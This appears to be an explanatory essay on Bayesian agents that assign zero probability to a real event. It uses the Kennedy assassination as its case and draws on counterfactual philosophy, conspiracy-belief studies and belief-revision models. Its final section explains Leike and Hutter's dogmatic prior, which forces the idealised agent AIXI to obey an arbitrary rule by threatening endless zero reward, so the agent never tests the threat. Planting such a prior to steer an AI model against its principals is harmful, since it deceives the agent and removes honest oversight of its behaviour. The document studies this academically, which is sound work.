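The denier needs less than Lewis's perfect match, because the two futures only have to look alike to the agent. Light showing that Oswald missed could travel through space forever, provided nobody caught it. Lewis doubted that two histories could stay nearly alike for long. For example, Nixon's memoirs might be slightly more sanctimonious in one of them, which might lead a few readers to make different decisions. Such small differences don't affect the denier's predictions if nobody could predict their results. The two pasts might lead to different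 election results in 2060, but the agent can still give each possible result the same probability under both. This is one way to understand Armstrong's condition that the world be stochastic enough.

In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2001), Elga argued that Lewis was wrong about the size of the miracle. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it has cooked. Elga takes the exact state of the world at 8:05, moves a few molecules in the pan slightly, and uses the laws of physics to work out what must have happened earlier. Without the change, the backward calculation has the egg leaping up into its shell, which takes perfect coordination between the pan, the egg and the surrounding air. With the change, the displaced molecules knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads, and the coordination fails. In the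 altered history, the egg was never in a shell. It formed in the pan long ago as a puddle of rotten slime, gradually became fresher, and warmed up between 8:00 and 8:05.

So one small miracle, even five minutes after the event, can connect a past in which Gretta cracked no egg to exactly the future we know. Her memory of cracking it and her neighbour's videotape still exist, but both are false traces that formed in equally strange ways. Elga concluded that apparent traces of an event, together with the laws and the absence of any sign of faking, fall far short of guaranteeing that the event happened. *Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences* (2011) defends Lewis by adding another criterion for how similar two possible worlds are.

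Elga's example makes the miracle smaller, but a Bayesian agent may not find the explanation more probable, because it requires a past full of eggs that unrot. Elga calls this a "finely tuned conspiracy in the motions of large numbers of microscopic particles". How improbable such a past is depends on the agent's prior for how the universe began. Of all the microscopic arrangements that look like a cooked egg in a pan, only a tiny fraction have a past in which someone cracked the egg, so an agent that considered them all equally likely would conclude that nobody did. The usual solution is to assume that the universe began in a highly ordered state, which makes ordinary pasts overwhelmingly more probable. An agent that assumes this should rate Elga's kind of past about as improbable as the gas molecules all gathering in one half of their box, and should prefer an exception to the laws at the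 instant of the shot.

### A created past and an invisible dragon

The naturalist Philip Henry Gosse proposed a scrambling point for the whole Earth in *Omphalos* (1857; the title is Greek for "navel"). He argued that life runs in cycles, from hen to egg to hen, so a creator has to start each cycle partway through. Whatever the creator makes will then show signs of a past it never had. The first trees would have had rings, and Adam would have had a navel. Gosse thought the same was true of fossils and layers of rock. He accepted that geologists would find exactly what they would find on an ancient Earth, and told them they could go on working as before.

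No fossil could change the odds between Gosse's Earth and an old one. His friend Charles Kingsley, a clergyman and novelist, objected instead that he could not believe God had written an enormous lie in the rocks. In Bayesian terms, this is an argument about the prior. Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1921 that the same reasoning allows the world to have begun five minutes ago, complete with people who remember a past. The rocks therefore don't support Gosse's date for the creation either, and he had to take it from another source, scripture. Likewise, nothing in the archives of Dallas supports the denier's certainty that nobody killed the president.

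Carl Sagan's dragon, from *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), is a more familiar example. A man says that a dragon lives in his garage. When a visitor asks to see it, he says it is invisible. The visitor suggests spreading flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but the man says it floats. He says an infrared sensor will not work either, because the dragon's fire gives off no heat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Belief in Belief* (2007), noticed that the man always knows in advance which results he will have to explain away, so somewhere in his mind he must have an accurate model of a garage without a dragon. Yudkowsky suggested that such a person may not believe in the dragon, but only believe that it is good to believe in it.

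The denier also knows how each test will turn out, but its predictions follow from what it actually believes, whereas the owner's come from a view of the garage that contradicts what he says about it. The denier believes that a miracle gave the president the wounds of a shooting victim and that nature took its usual course afterwards. It has to work out what evidence an assassination would have left, but it does this without secretly believing that one happened, much as a novelist works out what clues a fictional murder would leave.

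A belief can seem to count as a belief even if it makes no difference to any prediction. "Oswald's bullet killed Kennedy" and "Oswald's bullet missed" seem to mean different things, because they describe different paths for a bullet, and we understand the difference whether or not anyone could detect it. The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s held that a statement about the world has no meaning unless some possible observation could count for or against it. By that standard, the denier and the normal agent don't disagree about anything.

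The belief also affects some of the agent's other conclusions. The normal agent thinks that if Oswald had stayed at home, Kennedy would have survived the day. In Armstrong's version of the miracle, the president's head exploded for reasons unrelated to the shot, so the denier thinks he would have died anyway. The two agents also disagree about whether Oswald committed murder or only attempted it. No future observation will settle either disagreement, but both are reasons to call the denier's view a belief and not just words without meaning.

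### Conspiracy believers among people

Researchers have used Bayesian models to explain why people keep believing conspiracy theories. In these models, every hypothesis has a probability above zero, and the believers usually keep making bad predictions.

*Growing a Bayesian Conspiracy Theorist* (Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch, 2017) simulates a population of agents estimating a single quantity, such as how often a coin lands heads. The true value is 0.5. Each agent first draws random data, centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and forms its own estimate and degree of confidence. It then updates on the beliefs of other agents, but only those whose estimates are within 1.5 standard deviations of its own, and cuts its links with the rest. As an agent becomes more confident, its standard deviation shrinks, so it listens to a narrower range of opinions. If it finds no agents within that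 range, it becomes less confident and widens its search.

The simulation compared small networks, where agents had a search range of 10 out of 100, with large ones, where the range was 80 out of 100. The spread of beliefs was about the same in both, with some agents moving towards the truth and others keeping a mistaken estimate. But agents in the large networks became more confident, whether right or wrong, because they could find more others who already agreed with them. Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch (2018), in *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers*, again found that larger networks encouraged echo chambers among Bayesian agents.

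Madsen and colleagues call their agents fully rational, which is debatable. Each agent treats every conversation as fresh data, although two friends who have been talking to each other may be repeating the same few observations. It also chooses whom to hear by whether they agree with it, which does not follow from Bayes' rule. After the first draw, it never observes the world directly again. An agent that was sure the coin landed heads 60 per cent of the time would have to change its mind if it watched a few thousand tosses and counted them as evidence. The researchers also present their result as a challenge to Grimes, whom they understand as saying that large networks make conspiratorial beliefs untenable. But Grimes calculated how long real conspirators could keep a secret, so the simulation does not contradict his result.

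A model from City, University of London adds the cost of being wrong. Rigoli (2022), in *Deconstructing the Conspiratorial Mind*, proposed that people weigh their prior beliefs and the evidence, then accept whichever hypothesis they expect to have the better consequences. Let p be the probability a person gives to a conspiracy theory, a the cost of rejecting it if it is true, and b the cost of accepting it if it is false. If correct choices cost nothing, the person accepts the theory when

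p × a > (1 − p) × b, or equivalently p > b / (a + b)

If wrongly accepting a theory would be as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the person accepts the theory when it is more likely to be true than false. If wrongly rejecting it would be nine times as bad as wrongly accepting it, a probability of just over 10 per cent is enough. Rigoli's example is the false claim that COVID-19 vaccines reduce fertility. A young woman who badly wants children has more to lose by wrongly rejecting the claim than an older woman with grandchildren, so the model predicts that she is more likely to accept it, even though she would prefer it to be false.

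Rigoli ran simulations of the model and argued that it fits earlier findings, for example that anxiety and a lack of control make conspiracy theories more attractive. The paper contains no new data from people, and Rigoli notes that no one has yet tested the model's prediction that people also favour conspiracy theories they stand to gain from. The denier's certainty, unlike the beliefs in Rigoli's model, doesn't depend on the penalty for being wrong. The denier sets p, the probability of an assassination, to zero, so p × a is zero however large a becomes, and no penalty could make the denier accept that the assassination happened.

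*Nothing Happens by Accident, or Does It?*, an article in *Psychological Science*, reports three studies that found no link between believing in conspiracy theories and having a low prior for randomness, even when the alternative to randomness was explicitly somebody's malicious interference. Someone with such a prior should see a plan behind every coincidence, and would find it very hard to reach Armstrong's last stage, in which the president's death has no connection with the shot that somebody had just fired at him. But believers and non-believers judged randomness in much the same way, and both did well by a mathematical standard on which a pattern is more random the harder it is to describe briefly. These results do not rule out unusual priors about other things, such as how often governments lie.

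Conspiracy believers also differ from the denier in how their beliefs fit together and what they predict. *Bayesian Belief Protection* (Poth and Dolega, 2022) notes that people who believe in one conspiracy theory tend to believe in others, even when the theories contradict each other. The denier can take two incompatible theories seriously at once, but its probabilities for them can never add up to more than 1. Many popular conspiracy theories also make claims about the future. Someone who thinks that a vaccine causes infertility should expect fewer births among people who took it, and will be wrong. If they keep the theory and go on expecting the same thing, their predictions stay wrong, whereas Armstrong's agent keeps a false belief about the past even after its expectations have become almost normal.

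### How an agent could lose a belief of this kind

An agent that only updates by Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so any remedy has to add something to the rule. A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested letting the agent backtrack by undoing an earlier inference, as people do when they discover a mistake. A scientist who became certain of a result because an assistant reported it could go back to the probabilities they had before the report. To do this, the agent must keep a record of its earlier probabilities and what changed them. It must also decide which step to undo, which brings back the problem of which assumption to blame. Backtracking would still not help the denier if it started with the zero, since it would have no earlier nonzero probability to return to.

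Economists have worked on a different gap in the theory, which is what an agent should believe after an event it gave probability zero. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2022) call the Bayesian paradigm incomplete because it doesn't specify this. Roger Myerson's *conditional probability systems* fill the gap by specifying in advance what the agent would believe after any evidence, including evidence it considers impossible. *Lexicographic beliefs*, from Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, give the agent a ranked list of priors. The agent relies on the top one, uses the next to break ties, and moves down the list if it sees something the top prior ruled out.

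This harms the agent's decisions even when nothing surprising happens. Suppose that only the second prior on the list allows an assassination. An agent in charge of the president's security would keep the guards in Dallas only if sending them home gained it nothing under the top prior. Saving a single cent under that prior would outweigh any loss, however terrible, that was possible only under the second. Standard expected utility theory does not allow one consideration to take absolute priority over another.

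Neither method would make the denier accept the assassination, because the evidence from Dallas always had a positive probability. A designer could force the agent to move to a lower prior on its list by making the top prior rule out forgeries, accidents and miracles as well. But that agent would start out certain of several more things without good reason.

Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, proposed a rule that can respond to evidence that is merely very surprising. The agent has several priors and a "prior over priors", which represents how plausible it finds each one. It starts with only the most plausible prior. When news arrives, it checks the probability its current prior gave that news. If the probability is above some threshold, the agent updates by Bayes' rule. If not, it returns to the full set of priors, uses Bayes' rule to update how plausible each one is,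 and switches to the one that is now most plausible. It then updates that prior on the news.

Suppose an agent assigns a plausibility of 0.99 to the denier's prior and 0.01 to a normal one, with a threshold of one in 100,000. Under the denier's prior, the news from Dallas has a probability of about one in a million, which is below the threshold. Under the normal prior, which allows for an assassination, it has a probability of about one in a thousand. Multiplying each prior's plausibility by the probability of the news gives about 10^-6 for the denier's prior and 10^-5 for the normal one. The second product is larger, so the agent switches to the normal prior and becomes about 99.9 per cent sure of the assassination that evening.

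An agent that escapes the denial in this way has to give up *dynamic consistency*. A dynamically consistent agent still wants, when news arrives, to do what it would earlier have planned to do in that case. Ortoleva's 2010 working paper with the same title proves that an agent following the rule is dynamically consistent only if its behaviour fits a threshold of zero. With that threshold, the agent departs from Bayes' rule only after evidence to which its prior gave zero probability. Its prior gave the news from Dallas some probability, so it would keep using Bayes' rule and remain in denial.

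A bookmaker who knows that the agent will switch can exploit it. Before the shooting, the agent would give away a ticket that pays a dollar if somebody assassinates Kennedy and the news reports it, because it is certain the ticket is worthless. After the news, it would pay up to 99.9 cents to get the ticket back. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit even if Kennedy comes home safely by also selling the agent a second ticket that pays about a dollar if the news arrives. But the agent will pay only about a millionth of a dollar for this second ticket, so the guaranteed profit is no larger than that. Weinstein (2012) showed more generally, in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, that a decision-maker who rarely departs from Bayes' rule is open only to small guaranteed losses.

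Choosing the threshold is harder than the example suggests. Ortoleva's model has a single round of news, but the denier receives evidence for decades. Any particular sequence of 17 fair coin tosses has a probability below one in 100,000, so an agent that tested its prior against everything it had seen would soon reject even a good one. An agent that tested its prior only against the latest item could miss a large surprise that built up over many items.

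The agent may also keep the denier's prior after it fails the test. If the normal prior had started with a plausibility of one in 10,000, the denier's prior would still have been about ten times as plausible as the normal prior after the news, and the agent would have chosen it again. If the agent gives no plausibility to any prior that allows an assassination, it can only replace one prior that rules one out with another that does the same.

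## What harm does the false belief do, and at what stage?

Most of the harm comes from the explanations the agent adopts in place of the assassination, and little comes from the denial itself. Believing in a conspiracy or a miracle does more damage because it also changes what the agent expects about subjects unrelated to Kennedy. When a commenter asked whether an agent could get into trouble by investigating too little, Armstrong replied that the error is greatest after a moderate amount of investigation. He added that the problem arises when the assassination is relevant to a prediction and "you don't have many other relevant samples".

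### From no inquiry to an exhaustive one

An agent that has not heard about Kennedy's assassination expects him to stand for re-election in 1964, but its forecasts of the weather or the price of steel are as good as anyone's. Armstrong remarked that not believing in the assassination makes little difference to most people, presumably because they rarely have to act on that belief.

The false belief begins to do wider harm once a little inquiry has led the agent to believe in a conspiracy. People who can forge films and silence a hospital could presumably forge other things too, so the agent now has a reason to doubt unemployment figures, vaccine trial results and war casualty reports, along with any forecast it bases on them.

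An agent that investigates for long enough to prefer a miracle (some never do) can trust officials again, since it no longer thinks they faked anything, but it now has doubts about nature instead. Suppose it works as a coroner and compares Kennedy's death only with the sudden deaths it has examined itself. After N = 20 ordinary cases, the formula 2/(N + 3) gives the next one almost a 9 per cent chance of being a miracle, so the agent might stop investigating a poisoning too early.

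By the end of an exhaustive inquiry, the agent believes in a single exception and expects no others. It still counts one case wrongly. Suppose it wants to know how often a rifleman who fires at someone in a moving car kills them, and Dallas is the only case it knows. By Laplace's rule, a normal agent that has seen one hit in one attempt gives the next attempt a two-thirds chance of success. The denier thinks Oswald missed, so it gives one third. With n other cases to learn from, the gap between the two forecasts is

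1 / (n + 3)

With a hundred other cases, the gap falls below one percentage point. The one-off miracle is not quite an equivalent hypothesis for questions about rifles, because the two agents learn different things from the same shot. The formula also makes Armstrong's remark about relevant samples precise, at least for an agent that miscounts only one case.

### How distrust spreads, and what reverses it

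Distrust of officials can spread much further than one miscounted case. Suppose the denier considers two kinds of conspiracy. A narrow one faked only the events in Dallas, so 5 per cent of official statements on other subjects are false, as a normal agent also expects. A pervasive one controls most public institutions and makes 30 per cent of their statements false. All the numbers here are assumed. After the first bulletin, the denier thinks the narrow conspiracy is nine times as probable as the pervasive one, and so expects 7.5 per cent of other official statements to be false.

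The Dallas police, the hospital, the FBI and a presidential commission then each confirm the assassination. The denier takes each confirmation as evidence that the conspirators control another institution. If each is three times as probable under the pervasive conspiracy as under the narrow one, the four together multiply the odds of the pervasive conspiracy against the narrow one by 81, from 1 to 9 up to 9 to 1.

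The agent now turns to official statements on other subjects and checks 100 of them for itself. If 95 prove true, the odds shift towards the narrow conspiracy by a factor of

(0.95 / 0.70)^95 × (0.05 / 0.30)^5 ≈ 5 × 10^8

| What the denier has examined | Probability of the pervasive conspiracy | Other official statements it expects to be false |
|---|---|---|
| The first bulletin | 10% | 7.5% |
| Confirmations from two institutions | 50% | 17.5% |
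| Confirmations from four institutions | 90% | 27.5% |
| The same, and 20 other statements, 19 of them true | 14% | 8.5% |
| The same, and 40 other statements, 38 of them true | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| The same, and 100 other statements, 95 of them true | About 2 in 100 million | 5.0% |

The denier's error rises while it studies the assassination in Dallas and falls once it studies anything else. The peak in error that Armstrong describes at a moderate amount of investigation therefore depends on the order in which the agent investigates. An agent that checked the 100 statements before studying the shooting would reach the same final odds without ever becoming noticeably suspicious of officials. If an agent read only about the assassination, its error would not fall, and a fifth confirmation would increase it.

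The checks help only if the conspirators cannot influence them. Comparing an unemployment figure with the ministry's own files cannot reveal whether a conspiracy controls the ministry, because the files would match the figure either way. Conspirators cannot influence the sea, but they may have no reason to falsify a tide table, and then a correct table is equally probable under both hypotheses. The useful statements are those that a pervasive conspiracy would want to falsify and that the agent can check independently. The agent can almost never check statements about secret intelligence this way, so it could remain wrong about them long after it had come to trust the unemployment figures.

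In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, Keeley (1999) argued that many conspiracy theories are unreasonable because of this spreading distrust, not because they are unfalsifiable. Most people who believe that the platypus is a mammal or that gold is an element have never tested either claim. They rely on scientists, publishers and universities, and someone who has to include more and more institutions in a plot loses the grounds for believing almost anything. Keeley concluded that a believer must eventually drop the theory to keep any justified beliefs. The denier can keep a narrow version of its theory, though, because a sample of 100 suitable statements was enough to restore its trust in the rest.

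### When the zero infects a witness

The same thing can happen with a single source. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives the example of a text message asking for money. The message suggests that the sender is in trouble if the sender is a relative, but it suggests a scam if the sender is an acquaintance, who is much less likely to ask.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a simple model of this reaction in 2003. A reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one in effect tosses a coin. If the agent gives an event probability h and thinks the source reliable with probability r, then after the source reports the event,

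P(reliable | report) = hr / [hr + (1 − r)/2]

Suppose an agent considers a doctor 60 per cent likely to be reliable. If the doctor reports something the agent considers only 30 per cent likely, the doctor's probability of being reliable falls to 47 per cent. It rises to 65 per cent when a second independent doctor agrees, and to 72 per cent when a third does. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found the same fall and recovery in people's judgements. Their participants also trusted the sources less after learning that they had all attended the same poor school. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, also describes how agreement between independent witnesses can "give back" the credibility that one of them lost.

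An agent that gives the assassination zero probability can never regain trust in a doctor who reports it. One report makes the agent certain that the doctor is unreliable, and it concludes the same about every other doctor who agrees. The agent now also gives zero probability to the first doctor being reliable. If that doctor later examines the agent's own heart, the agent will ignore the diagnosis, however often the doctor has been right in the meantime.

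This happens because, in the model, a reliable source never makes mistakes. Allowing for a small chance of honest error keeps the original zero from creating others. Suppose a good forgery would fool a reliable doctor one time in a thousand. The report from Dallas then divides the odds on the doctor's reliability by 500, which lowers the probability from 60 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. Each correct statement about something the agent can check roughly doubles the odds, so nine of them bring the probability back to about 60 per cent.

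Distrusting a source can be worse than ignoring it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes another model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, in which a source can be so unreliable that one should believe the opposite of what it reports. A denier that thought this of doctors would take a doctor's report that it was healthy as evidence that it was ill. In the paper's experiments, people lowered their opinion of a source after it made an unexpected claim, such as recommending Valium for a severe cough.

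A conspiracy claim can also affect how people judge unrelated news. In *Trust Nobody* (Invernizzi and Mohamed, 2022), some of the 2,089 American participants watched a video suggesting that the fire at Notre-Dame was no accident, and the others watched one about why humans cannot ride zebras. Everyone then read an article about the Trump administration. Those who had seen the Notre-Dame video rated the article's accuracy about 16 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their trust in the media, universities and other providers of information fell by less than two points, and their trust in political institutions did not change significantly. Trust in the providers may have fallen less because people had years of experience with them but none with the article, though the experiment did not test this.

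*How exposure to conspiracy theories can reduce trust in government* (Einstein and Glick, 2015) did find an effect on trust in institutions. Participants read a news article that included a claim that officials had manipulated American labour statistics before the 2012 election and a calm rebuttal. Trust fell even in parts of the government that the claim did not directly involve. But it did not fall among readers whom the researchers also asked whether they believed the claim, so the effect may be fragile. Neither experiment made anyone certain of a conspiracy, whereas the denier is nearly certain of one on the first evening.

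More evidence does not always limit the damage. *Overconfidence and Prejudice* (2019) models a person who is certain they have more ability than they do. The recognition they receive always seems too low, and discrimination against the groups they belong to offers an explanation. The denier can explain a single surprising event by a cause limited to that event, but the overconfident person is disappointed year after year and needs a cause that persists. Further disappointments therefore strengthen a false belief about other people.

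### Correct forecasts and wrong decisions

Good forecasts guarantee good decisions only if the agent cares about nothing but what it will observe. Suppose every outcome is worth between 0 and U, and that whatever the denier chooses, its probability for any future observation is within ε of a normal agent's. Then the two agents' valuations of each choice differ by at most εU, and the denier's choice is at most 2εU worse than the best one, as the normal agent values them. If U is $1 million and ε is 0.1 percentage points, the shortfall is at most $2,000.

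A commenter, jollybard, tried to find a case where giving a real event zero probability would be fatal. In this case, an all-knowing examiner asks whether Oswald murdered Kennedy and kills anyone who gets it wrong. Another commenter, Nebu, replied that someone under threat of death will give the safest answer, even if they don't believe it. Jollybard conceded that the person would just lie.

The concession was too quick, because the denier will lie only if it thinks lying is safe. If it expects the examiner to follow the history books, it answers that Oswald did it, and lives. But if it believes the examiner knows what really happened, it answers "no", thinking this is both true and safe, and dies. Years of perfect forecasts about the archives would not help, because they concerned evidence that looks the same whether or not somebody murdered Kennedy, while this examiner's response depends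 on whether somebody did.

Watching someone else take the test would save the agent. If an earlier candidate answers "yes" and walks away, the agent learns which answer this examiner accepts, although it will conclude that the examiner is mistaken or working with the conspirators. The danger is greatest when an examiner asks the question once and the agent has nobody to watch. This is another case of Armstrong's shortage of relevant samples. Jollybard also thought that a single random zero would rarely have serious effects, because someone would have to know about it to set such a trap. That seems right for a random zero, but it is less reassuring when somebody chose the zero deliberately, since people seldom bother to fix an agent's beliefs about things that do not matter.

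No sample can help an agent that cares about the event and will never observe the result of its choice. Suppose a denier is on the jury at the trial of an alleged accomplice in Kennedy's murder. It may predict every exhibit and witness correctly, but it gives murder a probability of zero, so it will acquit on that charge however bad it considers freeing a guilty person. Nothing it sees afterwards will show it that the verdict was wrong.

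A decision can also depend on something in the future that nobody will observe. *The Fabric of Real Things*, an essay on which beliefs have meaning, uses the example of a spaceship that crosses the cosmological horizon, beyond which no signal can return. The ship still either continues to exist or doesn't. People who wanted to found a distant colony would have reason to launch it only if they thought it would survive beyond the horizon. An agent that gave its survival zero probability would not launch it, and would never receive evidence of the mistake.

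### One assassination or all of them

The harm the denier can do also depends on how much its zero covers. A *narrow zero* rules out only the assassination of Kennedy. A *wide zero* rules out the assassination of any president, past or future. With either one, an agent in charge of security would send the guards home in Dallas. After that day, the narrow zero concerns only the past, but the wide zero still applies to every president the agent has to protect.

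According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Secret Service*, assassins have attacked ten American presidents and killed four, including Kennedy. The Congressional Research Service's *Direct Assaults Against Presidents, Presidents-Elect, and Candidates* (2009) reports that 43 people had held the office by then. If we treat each president as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a rough forecast for the next one. The table assumes that both deniers use conspiracies to explain the killings they reject.

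| Agent | Chance that the next president appears to die by assassination | Chance that an assassin really kills the next president |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Narrow zero | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Wide zero | 11.1% | 0 |

The three agents would make the same bets on the next newspaper headline. But suppose that guards cost c, that a president's life is worth V, and that guards reduce the chance of a real killing by d. An agent that cares only about the president's life and the cost keeps them if

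d × V > c

The narrow denier underestimates the danger by about a fifth, which would rarely change its decision. If it has moved on to Armstrong's miracle, it counts the attacks correctly, because it accepts that Oswald fired. For the wide denier, d is zero. It expects about one president in nine to disappear unharmed under cover of a staged murder, so it dismisses the guards to save money. It would keep them only for some other reason, such as preventing the public panic that a staged murder would cause.

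The wide denier might do better if it explained the evidence by miracles instead of conspiracies, because it would then accept that four presidents really died. Four unrelated miracles, each with a prior of 10^-30, have a joint prior of 10^-120. A single strange law may be more probable than that, for example that whenever an assassin is about to succeed, something else kills the president at the same instant. An agent that believed this law would want guards as much as anyone, since keeping gunmen away would also prevent the miracles. But to prefer this law to one on which presidents die at random, guarded or not, the agent would need to compare guarded presidents with unguarded ones, which it cannot do if it has already dismissed all the guards.

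## When do the predictions fail to recover?

The denier's predictions recover if one of its remaining hypotheses predicts the evidence as well as the hypothesis that the assassination happened. They may not recover if the remaining hypotheses all rule out what the agent sees or fit it only roughly. Even if one fits perfectly, an agent that chooses its own observations may never make the ones that would reveal its errors, or may act on a false belief in ways that seem to confirm it.

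### When no hypothesis allows the evidence

Suppose a denier has only two hypotheses. Either Kennedy had a quiet day in Dallas, or conspirators buried a double in his place. The news from Dallas eliminates the quiet day. Decades later someone exhumes the body, and a DNA test that the agent considers infallible identifies it as Kennedy's. The double hypothesis gave that result zero probability, so P(E) is now zero, and Bayes' rule tells the agent to calculate

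P(H | E) = 0 / 0

for every hypothesis it has. The agent is left with no posterior and therefore no predictions.

Statisticians mostly set this case aside. Esponda and Pouzo's (2026) survey of how agents learn from wrong models, *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, gives the formula for the posterior with the proviso "when it exists". Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, define 0/0 as 0, which would leave the denier giving zero probability to everything it can think of. Their theorems avoid the problem by requiring that the agent's best hypothesis not rule out anything that can happen.

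A computer can arrive at 0/0 even when the exact probabilities are positive. Standard double-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about 5 × 10^-324. If every hypothesis gave each item of evidence a probability of 1/2, a program that multiplied these likelihoods would round every product to zero after 1,075 items. Programmers avoid this by adding the logarithms of the likelihoods instead.

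A designer can guarantee that the posterior always exists by giving a small prior to pure noise, the hypothesis that every yes-or-no observation is equally likely to go either way. Under this hypothesis, any sequence of n observations has probability 2^-n, which is never zero. But when the DNA test rules out the double, the denier becomes certain that everything it reads about Kennedy is noise. Even though every earlier document pointed to an assassination, it gives the next one only an even chance of doing so, and it never improves because it has no other hypothesis left. Its excess loss grows by ln 2, or about 0.69, with every document. After 100 documents, the excess is greater than 69.1, the most that a denier could ever accumulate if it gave a one-off miracle a probability of 10^-30.

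### Settling for the closest hypothesis

What happens in general to an agent whose hypotheses are all wrong? Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions its belief ends up concentrated on the hypotheses closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If P0 gives the true probabilities and Q the hypothesis's, then

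KL(P0, Q) = Σ P0(x) × ln [P0(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over every possible observation x. The result is the extra logarithmic loss per observation that an agent should expect if it relies on Q instead of the truth. It is zero only if Q matches the truth exactly, and infinite if Q rules out something that can happen.

Take a fair coin and an agent that considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 30 per cent of the time or 60 per cent of the time. The divergences are

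for 0.3: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.087

for 0.6: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020

By the law of large numbers, the logarithm of the odds on 0.6 against 0.3 grows by about 0.067 per toss on average. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the evidence favours 0.6 by about 790 to one, and after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses by about 10^29 to one. The agent becomes certain that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The coin is actually fair, so the agent stays wrong by 0.1 however long it watches. If it had also considered a fair coin, those 1,000 tosses would have favoured that hypothesis over 0.6 by about 700 million to one. Without that alternative, it never notices how badly 0.6 fits the tosses, much like Jaynes's robot with its defective parts.

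If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent may never settle on either. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, an agent watching a fair coin believes the probability of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75. Each head triples the odds on 0.75, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses, a lead of ten for heads or tails is quite normal, and it gives odds of about 59,000 to one. The lead keeps growing and vanishing, so the agent forever swings between being nearly certain of one false hypothesis and nearly certain of the other. It would forecast correctly if it gave each a probability of one half, but it only passes through that state between swings.

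The divergence is infinite for any hypothesis that gives zero probability to something that happens, so the closest hypothesis by this measure can be far off by ordinary standards. Suppose one document in a hundred from Dallas contains a clerical error that looks like a conspirator's slip. A denier allows two conspiracies, one that never produces such a document and one that produces it half the time. Zero is much nearer to 1 per cent than 50 is, but the first clerical error rules out the first conspiracy. The denier then expects half of all documents to contain an apparent slip. An equivalent hypothesis therefore has to allow for ordinary clerical errors. The one-off miracle does so easily, because ordinary clerks wrote the documents after it happened.

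A rough fit does not always do much harm. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a statistician who fits a curve to data and wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the right curve. A denier that considers only slip rates of 1 per cent or more will settle on 1 per cent and be wrong about each check by only one percentage point. Its total excess loss grows without limit, but only by about 0.01 per check, and such a small error would leave many decisions unchanged.

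### Tests the agent never runs

An agent investigating a question chooses which archives to open, and a false belief can influence that choice. The agent may then never see the evidence that would correct the belief, even if it gave the truth a positive prior. This problem doesn't arise with coin tosses, because the coin lands the same way whatever the agent believes.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this for AIXI, an idealised agent Hutter had defined mathematically. AIXI gives a positive prior to every environment a computer could simulate, updates by Bayes' rule, and takes the action it expects to bring the most reward over time. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it avoids.

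The paper's *dogmatic prior* can enforce any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be a small positive number. The dogmatic prior combines an ordinary prior over all environments with one extra environment, which gets 1/ε times the weight of the ordinary prior. While the agent obeys the rule, the extra environment behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts. Once the agent disobeys, it gives zero reward for ever, an outcome the paper calls hell.

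The theorem states that obeying the rule is the agent's only optimal action as long as it expects obedience to bring an average future reward above ε. While the agent obeys, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so its probability for the extra environment stays at 1/(1 + ε). Disobedience would bring nothing in that environment and at most 1 in any other, so its value is at most

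ε / (1 + ε)

which is less than ε. With ε at 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to hell, and it will obey for as long as obedience promises an average reward above 0.01. It never tests the threat, because testing it would mean disobeying.

The rule can be arbitrarily foolish. If it requires the agent to sit still, AIXI gets almost exactly as much reward as an agent that sits still, in any environment. A bad prior causes only a limited number of mistakes when an agent just has to predict a sequence that a computer could generate, but according to the paper, the prior's bias can last indefinitely when the agent also has to act.

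A denier could fall into the same trap if it thought that the conspirators would kill anyone who opened a certain archive. Suppose opening the archive has a value of 1 if it is safe and -1,000 if it isn't. The agent would then open it only if it thought the probability of the threat was below about one in 1,000. Finding no sign of a conspiracy elsewhere would not reassure the agent if it expected the conspirators to be just as careful there. Armstrong's argument depends on a thorough investigation, but an agent that thinks the next check could kill it may stop investigating long before a miracle becomes more probable than the conspiracy.

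AIXI will break the rule if it expects almost no reward for obeying, since it has little to lose. Leike and Hutter also mention two remedies: making the agent explore more than its expected reward would justify, or making it optimistic about what it has not tried. One visit to a harmless archive would end the denier's fear of it. But an agent willing to try everything will also open an archive that really is dangerous.

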